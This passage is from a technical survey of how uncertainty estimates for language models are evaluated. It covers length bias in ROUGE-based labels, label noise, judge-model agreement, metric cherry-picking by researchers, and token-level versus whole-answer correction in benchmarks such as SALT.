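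Human ratings did not settle which quality score to trust. He and colleagues compared 15 automatic scores with human ratings of 100 dialogue summaries, each rated in seven ways, and all 15 were negatively related to the ratings on average. Few uncertainty methods achieved a positive PRR when human ratings served as the quality score. The researchers still defend automatic scores because they cost less. They report in their introduction that automatic and human scores ranked the uncertainty methods somewhat similarly, but in their list of findings they call the two rankings inconsistent, which weakens the defence. They mainly advise using several quality scores that do not simply duplicate one another.

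### When both scores depend on length

Longer outputs tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the output's probability by a number below 1. Word-overlap scores also tend to fall with length because most of the extra words do not appear in a short reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two biases reinforce each other.

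Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". A model that replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris" shares only one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.2. Evaluators who need right-or-wrong labels often set the threshold at 0.3 or 0.5, so they would mark this reply wrong. If every word is one token with probability 0.9, the reply has an uncertainty score of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for "Paris" alone. The higher uncertainty score then counts as detecting an error, although both answers are right.

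Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven kinds of correctness score, using four models and four question sets. Answer length had a rank correlation of about −0.9 with sequence probability, −0.5 to −0.7 with ROUGE-L labels, depending on the threshold, and close to zero with labels from judge models. Length alone, used as an uncertainty score, competed well when correctness was measured by word overlap but came last when it was measured by judge models.

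Errors in the labels do less harm if they are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowers AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.74 and 0.66. These values are exact when half the answers are right. If only 20% are wrong, they fall to about 0.70 and 0.63. In both cases the better method stays ahead, apart from sampling noise. Labeling errors that depend on answer length can raise one method's AUROC and lower another's, and a larger test set does not remove this bias.

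*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how the results of methods for detecting false answers change when a judge model, GPT-4o mini, labels the answers instead of ROUGE-L. It used three question sets and two open models. For Mistral's answers to one question set, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average probability per token, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%.

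Not every score fell with the judge's labels. Perplexity's score rose on one question set when Llama wrote the answers. For most methods, the gap in scores between the two kinds of label also shrank when the models saw five sample answers first. The samples taught the models the format of the references, so part of the gap came from a difference in style.

### Choosing a score to flatter a method

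With so many quality scores available, a researcher can pick one that favours a particular method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* did this deliberately. The method that uses the lowest token probability in an answer reached the top three in 12.5% of comparisons when scores were averaged over several judges, and in 50% with the most favourable correctness score. For answer length alone, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

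The paper's first remedy is to use several judges and several versions of the instructions. The evaluator calculates the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averages the values. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and the benefit of adding more diminished after about ten. The same approach works for PRRs and gains.

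Averaging removes the judges' random disagreements but not the biases they share. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence might both depend on the answer's style, which would be harder to detect than a dependence on length.

A second remedy is to choose tasks that a program can check. Code that passes its tests is right even if it looks nothing like the reference. The paper also tests whether uncertainty rises on inputs with shuffled words and on unanswerable questions. This test avoids scoring the answers, but it does not measure what a reviewer would gain by correcting them.

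The paper combines results from many datasets and models using the Elo rating system from chess. Each combination of dataset and model counts as a game between two methods, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one of winning. This makes it harder to promote a method by reporting only its best result, though the rating still depends on which tasks are included.

### The case for graded scores and model judges

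Graded scores are still worth using despite the trouble with word overlap. A translation with one awkward phrase and a translation that reverses the meaning of a contract are both imperfect, but a reviewer should see the second one first. A right-or-wrong label can lose this difference. It also requires a threshold, and the results can depend heavily on the threshold chosen.

Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For labels made by applying a threshold to ROUGE-L scores, kappa with the human labels was about 0.46 at a threshold of 0.1 and about 0.2 at 0.3, and agreement was no better than chance at 0.5. A replacement test that uses graded scores doesn't need a threshold.

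The same data provide the best argument for model judges. A prompted judge agreed with the people at 0.80 to 0.85, almost as well as the people agreed with one another (0.83 to 0.86). In the example of ten summaries, a judge that recognized the paraphrases as true and the one-word errors as false would produce the right-hand column of the table. *The Illusion of Progress* found lower agreement on 200 answers, 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. Its sample deliberately included many cases where the two disagreed, so neither figure describes typical answers.

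This evidence comes from questions with short answers. Checking whether an answer matches "Paris" is easier than deciding whether a summary leaves out something important, and the GPT-3.5 ratings in the summarization benchmark did not match people's ratings well. Current models may judge summaries much better than GPT-3.5. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. That check should include very uncertain and very certain outputs, because a judge that makes more mistakes at one extreme will distort the ranking.

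### Whole outputs or parts

A long answer may contain one false sentence among twenty true ones. The standard test replaces the whole answer, but a reviewer would correct only the false sentence. An evaluator can instead score the uncertainty of each claim, line or token and replace only the most uncertain ones.

*How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* evaluates uncertainty scores by removing whole outputs. Six parsers turned 1,898 sentences into graphs of their meaning, and the uncertainty scores measure how much a parser's best 3 to 10 candidate graphs disagree. Two parsers with almost the same accuracy, 0.838 on a graded scale, had average PRRs of 0.183 and 0.154, so accuracy alone did not determine how well uncertainty ranked the graphs. Using more candidates did not generally help, and with ten, one parser's average PRR fell below zero.

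As with summaries, the conclusions depended on the quality score. Parsers that build a graph step by step had higher PRRs under one measure of graph similarity than under another, and the paper recommends using several measures. It uses two of its similarity measures both to compare candidates with each other and to compare the chosen graph with the correct one. Any quirk of such a measure would affect both the uncertainty score and the quality score, which could create a shared bias like the one from length.

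Replacing parts of an output is harder to evaluate because someone has to decide which parts are wrong. Malinin and Gales labelled individual tokens for speech but not for translation, where a valid synonym or a different word order would count as an error. Many newer benchmarks split a long answer into factual claims and ask a model to verify each one. Both steps can go wrong, and a false claim has no single replacement, since the reviewer might correct, qualify or delete it.

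#### Replacing tokens

The simulated annotator in *Did You Mean...?* replaces single tokens, and the model then continues from the corrected text. The score is exact match, so a program counts as right only if every token is right. If the model makes a confident mistake before the annotator steps in, the program counts as wrong regardless of any later corrections.

Under exact match, the gains from separate corrections do not add up. Suppose a program of 20 tokens has two errors, and correcting either one does not affect other tokens. Correcting one error leaves exact match at 0, and correcting both raises it to 1. If the outputs were scored by the share of correct tokens, each correction would add 0.05. Exact match therefore makes an uncertainty score look useless if it finds one error in each of two such programs, but good if it finds both errors in a single program.

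At higher confidence thresholds, the right token was usually among the model's five most probable, so an annotator could pick it from a list instead of typing it. The paper warns that real annotators might trust the list too much. In a related experiment, people chose among plain-English versions of whole programs. Over 93 choices, they corrected five wrong programs but changed four correct ones to wrong ones.

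#### Long answers with one correct form

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids disputes over wording by using tasks with only one correct answer. Its benchmark, SALT, includes tasks such as multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. It divides each answer into "atoms", such as one number in a matrix, and larger "lines", such as one row. A program checks every part by exact comparison.

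The main results use AUROC, which involves no removal or replacement, to measure how well confidence ranks the parts of an answer. Amit and colleagues found that the PRR almost always led to the same conclusions. Across more than 50 models, confidence ranked lines much better than atoms. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70 for atoms, so confidence would give little help to a reviewer looking for the one wrong number in a matrix. Pooling atoms from many answers can hide this weakness, because a model's confidence may be lower for every atom in a hard answer, whether or not that atom is wrong.

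Reasoning made errors rarer but harder to find. In relative terms, models that worked through the problem first had 78% higher precision (the share of generated parts that are right) but 23% lower AUROC than otherwise similar models.

SALT's exact labels can overstate how much correction an answer needs. The main analysis compares parts by position, so if a model skips the tenth letter of a 100-letter DNA sequence, each later letter sits one place too early and matches only by coincidence. A reviewer could repair the answer by inserting one letter, but the benchmark may count dozens of errors. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the sequences first, which changed the results for some tasks. They kept the comparison by position because they considered it more realistic.

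In a separate experiment on the DNA task, they did replace parts of a model's answer, correcting or corrupting earlier letters and having the model generate the next letter again. Errors anywhere in the preceding text made the next letter less likely to be right, and the accuracy of the whole preceding text had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters. Corrupting right letters lowered the next letter's accuracy more than correcting wrong ones raised it.

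A test that replaces parts of an answer and leaves the rest unchanged therefore misses some of the benefit of an early correction. Regenerating the rest would capture that benefit, but it would require new model runs and new uncertainty scores after each correction. The DNA task suits this experiment because each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter in the question. In an essay, correcting one sentence might also change what the next sentence should say.

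| Work | Unit | What happens to uncertain units |
|---|---|---|
| Malinin and Gales | Whole translation or transcript | Replaced with the reference |
| He and colleagues (summaries) | Whole summary | Replacement by the formula, probably removal in practice |
| *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* | Whole graph | Removed |
| *Did You Mean...?* | Token | Replaced, after which the model continues |
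| Amit and colleagues | Atom or line | Neither in the main results; replaced in the DNA experiment |

The choice of unit also affects how much reviewing effort an elimination ratio represents. In 100 answers of 50 tokens each, a ratio of 10% covers 500 tokens, which could be ten complete answers or five tokens in every answer. In the second case, the reviewer has to open all 100 answers and read enough of each to judge the marked tokens, so an evaluator who replaces tokens should also report how many answers contain at least one replaced token.
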